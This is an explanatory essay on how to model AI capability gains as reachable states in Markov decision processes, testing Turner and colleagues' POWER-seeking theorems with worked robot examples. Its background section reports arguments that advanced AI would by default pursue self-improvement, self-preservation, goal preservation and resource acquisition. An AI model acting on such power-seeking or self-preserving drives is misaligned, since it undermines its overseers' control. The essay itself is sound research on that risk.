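# Modelling capability gains as expanded state reachability in Markov decision processes

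## Capability gains, reachable states and power: the background

A capability gain is a change that lets an agent do more than it could before. For example, a robot that works in a building with locked doors might pick up a key, or practise on stiff door handles until it almost never fails to turn one. Its owner might also fit a faster processor, so that it plans a route in one second instead of sixty. The key is an object, the skill is learned and the processor is part of the robot, but each change lets the robot reach more places, or reach the same places sooner or more reliably.

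Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long suspected that agents with very different goals would all have reason to make gains like these. They first argued for this in words, and some later tried to prove versions of it, mostly in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. But the proofs are about power, which they define technically, and don't mention specific gains such as a key or a processor. They apply to capability gains only if a gain counts as power under that definition.

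### From a list of drives to a single idea

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One was self-improvement. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, argued that systems would have this drive because more efficient algorithms or faster learning would improve their performance for the whole of their future. He argued separately for drives to protect their goals, protect themselves, and acquire space, time, energy and matter.

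Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom sorted these aims into five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The robot's practised skill comes closest to cognitive enhancement, and the key is a resource or a very simple piece of technology. The processor is harder to place because Bostrom lists algorithms that make a mind run faster on given hardware under technology, but discusses extra computing resources, which have the same effect, under resource acquisition. A robot that plans sixty times faster has therefore gained technology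 if the cause is better code and resources if the cause is a better chip, although it can do much the same things afterwards.

Bostrom also attached conditions to each category. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it seems to for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. New technology takes resources to obtain, learn and integrate with existing tools, and an agent that heavily discounts the future may not find the effort worthwhile. A good model of capability gains should reproduce these exceptions as well as the general rule.

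Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither author made much explicit use of the word "power". Many later writers used it to cover the separate aims. Tarsney calls resources, information and cognitive enhancement "all clearly ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals". His formal argument is strongest for information. He measures power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it and act as before, so it keeps every lottery it had and may gain new ones. The argument also covers cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from evidence it already has. Tarsney is more guarded about all-purpose resources such as money or computing power, because it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that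 they help with every end.

Tarsney quotes the philosopher Gallow, who points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then it is trivially true that power is useful. To avoid this problem, a definition of power should let a modeller work out how much power an agent has from the layout of the agent's world, without knowing the agent's goal.

Thorstad (2026) raises a second caution in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he distinguishes the claim that something would help with most goals from the claim that most agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that capability gains are a form of power would support the claim about usefulness,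 but the claim about behaviour would need further argument.

### Treating a gain as a change of state

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Alexander Turner recalled an early intuition about why an agent's ability to do one thing tends to go along with its ability to do another. Death removes both abilities, and a speed power-up probably increases both. He had no formal account of this at the time, and his search for one led to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which defines power for Markov decision processes and proves theorems about when most goals favour actions that keep more of it.

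Those theorems hold for any finite Markov decision process that meets their conditions, whatever its states represent. The modelling proposal therefore has the state record what the robot has as well as where it is, so that "on the landing with the key" and "on the landing without the key" are different states. Picking up the key is then an ordinary move from one state to another. If the state with the key leaves more options open than the state the robot would otherwise occupy, the capability gain is a gain in power, and the existing theorems cover it without new mathematics about tools, learning or hardware. A modeller would only need to write the gain into the state correctly and check the theorems' conditions.

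That would be a lot to get from a small change of notation, which is a reason to be careful with it. Turner and colleagues prove their main results for agents that already act optimally and can see the full state of their world. These assumptions fit the example of the key better than that of the processor, because an agent that always finds the best plan has little use for faster planning.

### A building with five states

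Turner and colleagues begin with a Markov decision process (MDP) without rewards. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

As a small example, suppose the robot starts in the hall of its building, where there is a key. If it goes left, it goes out to the yard and the door locks behind it. If it goes right, it takes the key and climbs to a landing with two locked doors, one to a store and one to a lab. The key opens either door, but the door the robot goes through then shuts for good.

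| State | Going left leads to | Going right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Yard | Landing |
| Landing | Store | Lab |
| Yard | Yard | Yard |
| Store | Store | Store |
| Lab | Lab | Lab |

The yard, the store and the lab are terminal states: every action leads back to the same state, so the robot can never leave. All transitions in the table are certain, but an MDP can also have random ones. If the lab door jammed one time in ten, going right on the landing would lead to the lab with probability 0.9 and back to the landing with probability 0.1.

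The reach of a state is the set of states that the agent can get to from it with positive probability. In one or more steps, the robot can get from the hall to all four other states, from the landing to the store and the lab, and from the yard only to the yard itself. Reach also depends on the time allowed, since within one step the robot can get from the hall only to the yard and the landing.

A policy specifies which action to take in each state. With two actions and five states there are 2⁵ = 32 policies, but they produce only three different journeys from the hall, since the robot's choice of action inside a terminal state makes no difference. Turner and colleagues describe a journey by its visit distribution, which is the number of times the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. A visit after t steps counts as γᵗ, where the discount rate γ (gamma) is a number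 from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, the journey to the yard has 1 visit to the hall and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 visits to the yard. The journey to the lab has 1 visit to the hall, 0.9 to the landing and 8.1 to the lab. Both add up to 10, because the total is always 1/(1 − γ).

A reward function R gives the robot a goal by assigning a number to each state. The value of a journey is the sum of its visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. Suppose the hall is worth 0.2, the yard 0.6, the landing 0.1, the store 0.3 and the lab 0.9. At γ = 0.9 the yard journey has value 0.2 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.6, the store journey 2.72 and the lab journey 7.58, so the best policy takes the key and goes to the lab. If γ falls to 0.1 in the same building with the same rewards, rewards beyond the robot's next step count for little. The yard journey then has value 0.27 and the lab journey 0.22, so the best policy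 leaves the key and goes to the yard. The robot's choice to leave the key illustrates Bostrom's exception for agents that heavily discount the future.

### The POWER of a state

A single reward function shows how useful a state is for a single goal. Turner and colleagues wanted a measure of how useful it is for goals in general, so they averaged over many reward functions. They write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

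POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the state and V(s, γ) is the optimal value, the value of the best journey that starts from s under reward function R. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which the modeller has to choose. The agent follows the best policy for each reward function, and the resulting values are then averaged.

The other two parts of the formula are corrections. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot control. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step, because the discounted visits from the first step onwards add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For the example rewards at γ = 0.9, the hall contributes (7.58 − 0.2)/9 = 0.82, which is 0.9 of the lab's reward plus 0.1 of the landing's. When all rewards lie between 0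 and 1, so does POWER. The formula fails at γ = 1, but Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously up to that point, so its value there is the limit as γ approaches 1.

A state's POWER depends heavily on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to the yard and 0 to everything else, then the yard has POWER 1 and the landing has POWER 0, however many doors the landing has. The usual neutral choice, which Turner and colleagues use in their numerical example, is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. They also prove theorems about most reward functions, and these theorems do not depend on the choice of distribution.

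*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a measure of human power by Heitzig and Potham that is similar to POWER. It treats a goal as a set of states, and a person's power depends on how capable they would be of reaching that set if they pursued it.

### Why n places to end up give n/(n + 1)

A robot with γ = 1 is perfectly farsighted and loses nothing by travelling, so only the reward of the state where it finally stays counts. If it can choose freely among n terminal states and has nowhere else to stay, it picks the one with the highest reward. When rewards are independent and uniform, POWER is therefore the average of the largest of n uniform draws.

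The largest of the n draws is below x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ, so its density is n·xⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying by x and integrating from 0 to 1 gives an average of n/(n + 1). The yard has one place to end up, so its POWER is 1/2. The landing has two, which gives 2/3, and the hall has three, which gives 3/4. Turner and colleagues give the same values for one and two draws.

The remaining calculations in this section apply their definition to new cases and do not come from their paper. At other discount rates, the yard's POWER stays at 1/2 and the landing's at 2/3, because the robot is in its final place after at most one step. The hall's POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12, which rises from 0.667 at γ = 0 to 0.734 at γ = 0.9 and 0.75 at γ = 1.

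The rule has conditions that are easy to overlook:

- It counts places to stay, and reach counts every state. The hall reaches four states but has only three places to end up, and ten more corridors on the way to the lab would add nothing at γ = 1.
- A place to stay need not be terminal. If the robot could wait on the landing for ever, the landing would have three options and POWER 3/4.
- The robot must be able to choose. If the landing had a single door that led to the store or the lab at the toss of a coin, both rooms would still be within reach, but POWER would fall to 1/2, the same as in the yard.

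Each additional option also raises POWER by less than the one before. Going from one terminal state to two raises it by 1/6, while going from nine to ten raises it by 1/110, or about 0.009. A key to one more room therefore raises a robot's POWER much more if the robot can enter only one room than if it can already enter nine.

In the building, taking the key moves the robot from the hall, with POWER 3/4, to the landing, with POWER 2/3. The robot seems to lose power by gaining a tool because it could still reach the yard from the hall. Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER. Taking the key leads to 2/3 and walking out leads to 1/2, so taking the key seeks more POWER. It is also the better choice for most goals if the robot is farsighted, since the best of the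 three final rooms lies beyond the landing two times out of three.

The two results do not always go together. In the AXRP interview, Turner imagined an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and that can spend an extra step on an upgrade that adds the missing spot. The upgrade slightly increases the agent's power, but for most goals about where to be, the agent does best to go there at once. If there are a hundred possible destinations and each goal is to be at one of them, the upgrade helps with one goal and only delays the other ninety-nine. An agent that refuses the upgrade can still reach ninety-nine destinations, unlike the robot, which permanently loses access to two rooms if it refuses the key.

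## Writing a tool, a skill or a hardware upgrade into the model

To model a capability gain as a change of state, a modeller has to decide, in order, where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the state records about the agent's capabilities, what each action does with and without them, and how the agent acquires them. The boundary comes first because a gain on the agent's side of it never appears in the states. The transition tables in this section, and the numbers calculated from them, are new examples built on published definitions.

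### Where the agent ends

In an MDP, the agent is only whatever chooses the actions. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment, even though they are inside its body, and so does any key it carries. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

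A practised skill can belong to the agent or the environment, depending on what counts as an action. An exercise in the same chapter asks where to draw the line between the two for someone driving a car, whose actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of where to drive. Suppose a learner practises parallel parking. If her actions are muscle twitches, she could always have made the right ones, and practice changes only her policy, which determines the ones she chooses. If her action is "park here", her reflexes belong to the environment, and practice changes what happens when she chooses that action.

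Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, pointed out that researchers can formulate the same problem with a pre-processing step on either side of the agent-environment boundary, and that optimal values depend on which side they choose. POWER is an average of optimal values, so any POWER figure also assumes a particular boundary, and a modeller who compares states before and after a gain should keep it fixed. This is awkward if the gain itself seems to move the boundary. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

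There is also a practical reason to put gains on the environment's side. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the MDP, but no standard model of the agent, a gap that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises. A modeller who leaves a gain inside the agent therefore has no standard way to represent it.

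### Adding a capability variable

Suppose the robot picks up its key on half of its trips, and the state records only where it is. On the landing, the modeller can then only give "open door" a probability of 0.5 of leading to the lab. Attempts are independent in this model, so at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 0.75. But a robot with the key succeeds at once and a robot without it fails every time, so the true probability of getting in stays at 0.5 however often the robot tries.

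The Markov property requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, and the model fails because its state leaves some of this out. Adding a capability variable c, which records what the robot has acquired, fixes the problem. Each state becomes a pair (s, c), where s is the old state and c is, for example, 0 without the key and 1 with it. Three positions and one key give six states. With four separate tools, c has 2⁴ = 16 values, and three positions give 48 states. This growth affects any measure that counts states.

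Models of this kind are already common. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an example of a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery charge is either high or low. The robot can always finish a search started on high charge, but a search on low charge may drain the battery, and then someone has to rescue it. The charge level affects what the action "search" does, so it is effectively a capability variable. Turner and colleagues also split states into variables in their example of a robot in three similar rooms, where they describe the robot's position by a room number and a place within the room.

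### Keeping one fixed set of actions

Turner and colleagues define their MDPs with a single finite set of actions that is the same in every state, so getting the key changes what an action does but doesn't add a new one. "Open door" can be in the robot's set of actions from the start and do nothing until c = 1. The can-collecting robot does not fit this definition as it stands, because it may recharge only when its charge is low. A modeller can make it fit by adding "recharge" to the high-charge state and giving it no effect there.

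*Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) uses a compact notation for such cases and illustrates it with a coffee-delivering robot. Each action has a list of conditions, each with its own effects and probabilities. In this notation, "open door" takes two lines. If the agent is on the landing with the key, the action leads to the lab with probability 1, and otherwise it changes nothing.

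Adding an action that does nothing can still change the robot's POWER, because it lets the robot stay where it is. On the landing of the five-state building, such an action would let the robot wait forever, raising its POWER from 2/3 to 3/4 at γ = 1 even though the robot has gained no tool.

A modeller can avoid this by giving the inert action the same effect as an action that already works in that state. Before the robot has the tool, "use tool" on the landing could lead to the store, just as "go left" does. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they have the same transition probabilities there. An equivalent action adds no new journey, so it leaves POWER unchanged. The inert action can also safely do nothing if the robot can already wait in that state.

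### A key

As a full example, suppose a robot is in a building with a hall, a landing and a lab. A key hangs in the hall, and the lab door closes permanently behind the robot once it enters. The robot can walk between the hall and the landing, take the key, or try to open the lab door.

| State | Walk | Take key | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, no key | Landing, no key | Hall, key | No change |
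| Landing, no key | Hall, no key | No change | No change |
| Lab, no key | No change | No change | No change |
| Hall, key | Landing, key | No change | No change |
| Landing, key | Hall, key | No change | Lab, key |
| Lab, key | No change | No change | No change |

The robot cannot get into the lab without the key, so the third row is there only because the table pairs every position with every value of c.

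"Take key" in the hall changes c from 0 to 1, and this transition represents the acquisition. "Open door" on the landing then leads to the lab instead of leaving the robot where it was. Apart from these two entries, the robot moves the same way with and without the key.

In the table, acquiring the key also takes time. Suppose that each visit to the lab is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and γ = 0.9. A robot that starts in the hall with the key reaches the lab after two steps, for a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that first has to take the key arrives one step later, for a value of 7.29. If it also failed to pick up the key one time in five and had to try again, the value would be 7.11. Other drawbacks and risks can be added just as easily. For example, adding a transition from c = 1 back to c = 0 allows the robot to drop the key.

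### A skill

A skill is harder to write down, because it often consists of actions that the agent could already take. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced a precise way to describe such routines, called options. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In one of their examples, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Under its policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open.

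Packaging actions in this way cannot add a reachable state. If an option can take the agent from one state to another, it does so through a series of basic actions, each with a positive probability of leading to the next state. The agent could have taken those actions one at a time, so it could already reach the final state. Sutton and colleagues point out that adding options also leaves the optimal values unchanged, because the agent can do just as well with its basic actions. POWER depends only on optimal values, so it doesn't change either.

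Suppose the robot is in front of a door with a stiff handle. To open the door, it has to press the handle down and then push. It can also practise, after which it can run both movements as a single routine.

| State | Press | Push | Practise | Run routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle up, unpractised | Handle down, unpractised | No change | Handle up, practised | No change |
| Handle down, unpractised | No change | Lab, unpractised | No change | No change |
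| Lab, unpractised | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Handle up, practised | Handle down, practised | No change | No change | Lab, practised (2 steps) |
| Handle down, practised | No change | Lab, practised | No change | Lab, practised (1 step) |
| Lab, practised | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The unpractised robot can press and push its way into the lab in two steps, and the routine also takes two. With the same rewards as before, going straight in is worth 8.1 and practising first is worth 7.29. For any goal that gives practised and unpractised states the same reward, the robot therefore gains nothing by practising, and loses value whenever the delay matters.

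The number of steps in the last column affects the robot's value. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, a related model in which actions can take different lengths of time. If a modeller counted the whole routine as one step to keep an ordinary MDP, the practised robot's value would rise from 8.1 to 9, although its arm moves no faster.

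Sutton and colleagues show one reason skills are useful in practice. They built a grid of four rooms joined by hallways and gave the agent eight routines for walking from a room to one of its exits. They set a goal in one of the hallways and calculated the value of each cell in repeated rounds. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per round, and most cells still had their starting value of zero after two rounds. With the hallway routines, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. The agent's world was the same in both cases, but the calculation was much shorter with the routines.

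*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) compares this with programming. A programmer with plenty of time and only one task might do best in assembly language, which gives exact control over the hardware, but most large software projects would be infeasible without higher-level languages. The optimal agent in an MDP is like a programmer with unlimited time, so the model leaves out the main benefit of routines.

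Routines can reduce what an agent can do if they replace its basic actions. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway routines alone could never solve the task, because they stop only at hallways. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a learned door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle.

### A faster processor

A faster processor may let the robot act sooner without changing what any action does. Suppose the robot has to plan for 60 seconds before each action, and acting takes almost no time. In the hall, it can install a new processor that cuts the planning time to one second.

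| State | Walk on | Fit processor |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, slow | Landing, slow (60 s) | Hall, fast (60 s) |
| Landing, slow | Lab, slow (60 s) | No change (60 s) |
| Lab, slow | No change (60 s) | No change (60 s) |
| Hall, fast | Landing, fast (1 s) | No change (1 s) |
| Landing, fast | Lab, fast (1 s) | No change (1 s) |
| Lab, fast | No change (1 s) | No change (1 s) |

An ordinary MDP leaves out how long each action takes, so the fast robot and the slow one move through the building in exactly the same way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the steps of an MDP can be successive decisions of any length and need not be fixed intervals of real time.

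Whether the upgrade looks worthwhile depends on whether the modeller discounts rewards per decision or per second. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per decision. Walking straight to the lab takes two decisions, so a reward there counts for 0.98 of its full value. Fitting the processor first takes three decisions, which lowers this to 0.97, so the upgrade is not worthwhile. If the discount factor is instead 0.99 per second, the robot without the upgrade arrives after 120 seconds, when the reward counts for only 0.30 of its full value. The robot that upgrades first arrives after 62 seconds, when the reward counts for 0.54. Discounting per second is correct if the outside world keeps changing while the robot plans.

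It also amounts to giving the two robots different discount rates per decision: 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55 for the slow one and 0.99 for the fast one. Turner and colleagues use a single γ for all states, so the model no longer has the form their theorems require. A modeller can restore that form by making every step one second long and adding states in which the slow robot is still planning. In those states, every action moves the countdown on by one. The slow robot then needs 60 states in the hall, 60 on the landing and one in the lab, compared with three for the fast robot, so the total rises from 6 states to 124.

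The same problem arises at much shorter intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone controller that acts every 0.03 seconds and so makes 1,000 decisions in a 30-second mission. Hardware twice as fast would allow 2,000. If the modeller left γ at 0.99 per decision, the faster drone would discount the end of the mission far more heavily than the slower one. To make both drones discount outside time at the same rate, the modeller has to set the faster one's γ to the square root of 0.99, or about 0.995.

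Speed can also matter if the world changes by itself. If the lab door locked after 90 seconds, only the upgraded robot would arrive in time. To include such a deadline, the modeller has to add a clock to the state.

### Which gains fit, and which need a stipulation

A gain fits the model if the agent could not have produced the same result before the gain by choosing its existing actions in the right order. The key fits because no series of movements opens the door without it. The same goes for a stronger gripper, a password or a charged battery. These gains change what actions do, so c represents a real difference in the agent's situation.

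Some series of movements would already get the unpractised robot past the stiff handle, so a modeller who wants practice to open up the lab has to stipulate that the robot cannot get in before practising. Suppose the door needs a particular series of ten movements, each chosen from four. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible series, so a robot that moved at random would have roughly a one in a million chance of getting the series right on a given attempt. The optimal agent in the theorems would get it right the first time, so rounding that chance down to zero removes something the agent could do. The modeller has then assumed the gain, and any proof that practice adds options only restates that assumption.

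Moving the boundary between agent and environment is a more defensible way to include a skill. Suppose the agent only gives the command "turn the handle", and a separate controller moves the arm. The controller then belongs to the environment, and practice can raise the command's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.95. This is a real change in what an action does, so c can record it. With the earlier rewards, standing outside the door is worth 8.18 before practice and 8.95 after it. However, the model can no longer represent an agent that works out the arm movements for itself, so this boundary suits a robot only if its planning system has no direct access to its motors.

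A processor passes the test only if time is part of the result. The slow robot can walk to the lab, but it cannot get there within two seconds.

### Models that give the agent an internal state

So far c has combined facts about the world, such as who has the key, with facts about the agent, such as what it has practised. Other models separate them. In the general setting of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent has an internal state z, which determines its next action, and the world has a state w. After each action the agent receives an observation and updates z. The ordinary MDP is a simplification in which the observation reveals everything, so one symbol can stand for both z and w.

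A Cartesian world model makes a similar separation and has no reward function. It contains environmental states, internal states, observations and actions, linked by four functions. These determine an action's effect on the environment, the resulting observation, the update to the internal state, and the choice of the next action. A modeller can use them to specify where a gain occurs. The key changes the effect of an action, a better camera changes the observations, a better memory changes how the agent updates its internal state, and practice or faster planning changes how it chooses actions.

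For the stiff door, the internal state could be 0 before practice and 1 after it. At 0 the robot presses the handle and lets go, and at 1 it presses and then pushes. The door works the same way in both states. This description is more accurate than declaring the lab unreachable, because it attributes the failure to the robot's choices. But the power-seeking theorems then don't apply to the gain, because they assume that the agent can choose the best policy for its goal, and it can't if the internal state determines its choices.

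An MDP can also include some mental activity. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows states that are "entirely mental or subjective" and actions that control what an agent thinks about, so practising or planning can be an action that changes c. The modeller still has to specify what the new value of c makes possible, and the question about existing actions applies as before.

### Models whose available actions vary

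Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, studied problems in which the available actions vary randomly. In online advertising, for instance, an advert may be missing because its campaign has expired. They turned such a problem into an ordinary MDP by adding the set of available actions to the state. This is the (s, c) construction with the available actions as c, and their work shows that it is sound. They also note that with m basic actions, the number of states can grow by a factor of 2ᵐ, so ten actions can turn five states into 5,120.

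In the model of Boutilier and colleagues, the agent gets a new random set of actions each time it enters a state, whatever happened before, whereas a robot that has taken a key keeps it. To model a capability gain, the next value of c has to depend on the current value and on the agent's action. Boutilier and colleagues avoid most of the growth in the number of states by averaging over the available actions, which works only because the draws are independent of the past. In a model of acquisition, averaging would erase the record of what the agent has acquired.

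Their model adds a way to treat unreliable capabilities. In their small example, the agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying put. It can also earn 1/2 by moving to a second state, where an action worth 1 is available with probability p. If that action is unavailable, the agent earns nothing on the way back. At p = 0.3, an agent that assumes the action will be available keeps moving and averages 0.4 per step, less than it would earn by staying. A modeller could use the same method for a robot with a key card that the reader accepts only some of the time. One variable would record whether the robot has the card and another whether the reader is working.

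In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019), Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues considered action sets that keep growing. Their examples include robots that receive new control components, and agents that create new options of the kind Sutton and colleagues describe. An outside process adds new actions between episodes (separate runs of the task), with no limit on their number. Chandak and colleagues note that including the available actions in the state does not work here, because the set of states would then have to change between episodes.

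They also prove a limit on how much further actions can help. In their model, similar actions have similar effects, and the agent's possible loss from lacking some actions is at most

γ × ρ × ε × R_max / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest gap between neighbouring available actions, ρ limits how quickly effects can change from one action to the next, and R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = R_max = 1, reducing the gap from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the maximum loss from 1.8 to 0.9. The loss approaches zero as new actions fill the gaps.

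This model would add open-ended growth to the encoding, since c would have no final value. But the theorems of Turner and colleagues require finite sets of states and actions. The agent in Chandak and colleagues' model also never chooses to acquire anything, so a modeller can't compare the POWER of acquiring a capability with that of an alternative action. To use the theorems, the modeller has to list in advance every capability the agent might acquire and specify which actions lead to each one.

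## Testing whether the gain expands reach

Once a gain is in the model, the modeller can test whether it gives the agent more options. No gain that an agent can acquire for itself passes the obvious test, which is to compare what the agent can reach before and after the acquisition.

### Why acquisition never enlarges reach

Turner and colleagues count a state as reachable if the agent has any chance of getting there, however small the chance and however long it takes. Suppose the agent has no tool in state u and has just acquired one in state t, and let x be any state reachable from t. If the agent can get from u to t with probability p, and from t to x with probability q, then it can get from u to x with probability at least p × q, because by the Markov property the chances after t don't depend on how the agent got there. Both p and q are positive, so p × q is too, and x was already reachable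 from u.

Reachability is transitive, so any state an agent can reach after a move was already reachable before it. This is the main difficulty for the idea that a capability gain is a move to a state with more reachable options. The argument is a new derivation from the published definition.

The robot example shows the problem. If the robot starts in the hall without the key, it can reach five states: the hall and the landing without the key, and the hall, the landing and the lab with it. If it starts in the hall with the key, it can reach only the last three, because the table has no action for putting the key back. By this count, the robot loses two options when it picks up the key. If it could put the key back, the two counts would be equal.

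Reach can grow only if the model has no route from u to t. For example, the robot's owner might fit a faster processor during a visit that the modeller leaves out. The robot then cannot choose to acquire the processor, and the modeller is comparing two states that no action connects.

After Harris published *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems* (2022), in which he calculated the POWER of positions in small mazes, a reader raised an informal version of this difficulty. The reader argued that every decision rules something out, so a person's options can only shrink over a lifetime, and a baby would have more power than an adult. Harris agreed with the reasoning.

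POWER has a similar limit, which follows from a lemma that Turner and colleagues prove:

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − γ) × r + γ × max E[POWER(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the lowest average reward that any action brings at the next step, and the maximum is over the available actions. At γ = 1 the first term disappears, so no action can lead, on average, to a state with more POWER than the agent already has.

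This holds only on average, so a lucky outcome can still raise POWER. Suppose an attempt to make a tool succeeds half the time and leads to a state with POWER 5/6, while failure leads to a state with POWER 2/3. If the agent has no better option than trying, its POWER beforehand is the average, 3/4. Success then raises its POWER by 1/12 and failure lowers it by the same amount. Reach cannot rise even after a success, because it already included every outcome with positive probability.

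### An example with five rooms

Suppose an agent in state u can settle permanently in room x1 or x2, or take one step to craft a tool, which leads to state t. From t it can settle in any of five rooms, x1 to x5. A third state, n, is like u but without the materials for the tool, so the agent can only settle in x1 or x2. The tool has no use once the agent has settled, so x1 is the same state in the model whether or not the agent arrives with the tool.

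With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, t has POWER 5/6 because the agent can end up in five places from there, and n has POWER 2/3 because from n it can end up in only two. The POWER of u is also 5/6, since a perfectly farsighted agent loses nothing by crafting first. Acquiring the tool therefore doesn't increase the agent's POWER, even though the tool opens three more rooms.

If γ is below 1, the step spent at t matters. An agent at u either settles at once in the better of x1 and x2, or passes through t and settles in the best of the five rooms:

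POWER(u, γ) = E[ max( M₂, (1 − γ) × R(t) + γ × M₅ ) ]

M₂ is the higher of the rewards in x1 and x2, and M₅ is the highest reward in the five rooms. The table gives the results, with γ = 0 again meaning the limit as γ approaches 0.

| Measure | u | t | n | Change from u to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States within one step | 3 | 5 | 2 | +2 |
| States within any number of steps | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| POWER at γ = 0 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.667 | +0.083 |
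| POWER at γ = 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.833 | 0.667 | +0.064 |
| POWER at γ = 0.9 | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.667 | +0.018 |
| POWER at γ = 0.99 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.667 | +0.002 |
| POWER at γ = 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0 |

A modeller can therefore detect the gain by limiting the number of steps, by discounting, or by comparing t with n instead of u.

### Limiting the number of steps

The k-step reach of a state includes only what the agent can get to from it within k steps. Within one step, an agent at u can get to x1, x2 or t, and an agent at t can get to all five rooms. Within two steps, an agent at u can also get to all five.

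In general, if acquisition takes m steps, everything within k steps of t is within k + m steps of u, so starting with the capability saves at most m steps. For example, the robot can get from the hall to the lab in 2 seconds with the faster processor, compared with 62 if it has to fit the processor first. Only the fast robot can reach the lab within a limit of 2 to 61 seconds, but both robots can if the limit is 62 seconds or more.

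The result depends on k, so the modeller needs a reason for the value they choose. The choice is arbitrary unless the world sets a deadline, such as a lab door that locks after 30 seconds.

Turner and colleagues make this criticism of empowerment, an older measure from information theory. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes n steps later. In a world without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about then. At u, it is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits after one step, compared with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits at t. After two steps, it is 2.32 bits at both.

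They also point out that empowerment can miss control over the route. Suppose a robot in a hall goes through one of two corridors to one of two rooms, where it stays. Each corridor leads to a different room unless the robot has a pass, which lets it reach either room from either corridor. With or without the pass, the robot can reach two corridors in one step and two rooms in two steps, so k-step reach and empowerment both miss the gain. POWER detects it if γ is between 0 and 1, because the robot with the pass can choose the better corridor and the better room independently. At γ = 0.5, the robot's POWER in the hall is 0.667 with the pass and 0.617 without it.

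### Comparing with the state where the chance is lost

The gap between t and n is 1/6 at every discount rate. At γ = 1, the change from u to t is zero, so only this gap shows that the tool matters. It compares having the tool with having lost the chance to get it, much as Turner and colleagues compare the actions open to an agent.

The gap depends on the loss being permanent, or at least slow to reverse. If an agent at n could fetch new materials in two steps and then craft the tool in one, n would be three steps from t. At γ = 1, the POWER of n would rise to 5/6 and the gap would disappear. Similarly, the robot that leaves the key in the hall and walks to the landing can always go back for it, but in the building with the yard, a robot that leaves without the key loses it permanently.

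The comparison is easy here because an agent at t can settle in any room that is open to an agent at n. Suppose instead that the tool is too bulky to carry into x2. The agent could then reach x1, x3, x4 and x5 from t, but only x1 and x2 from n. With uniform rewards, t still has higher POWER (4/5 against 2/3), but an agent whose goal is x2 would be better off at n. Tarsney warns more generally that, without information about an agent's final goals, its options cannot always be ranked by power.

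### How far an acquisition can raise POWER

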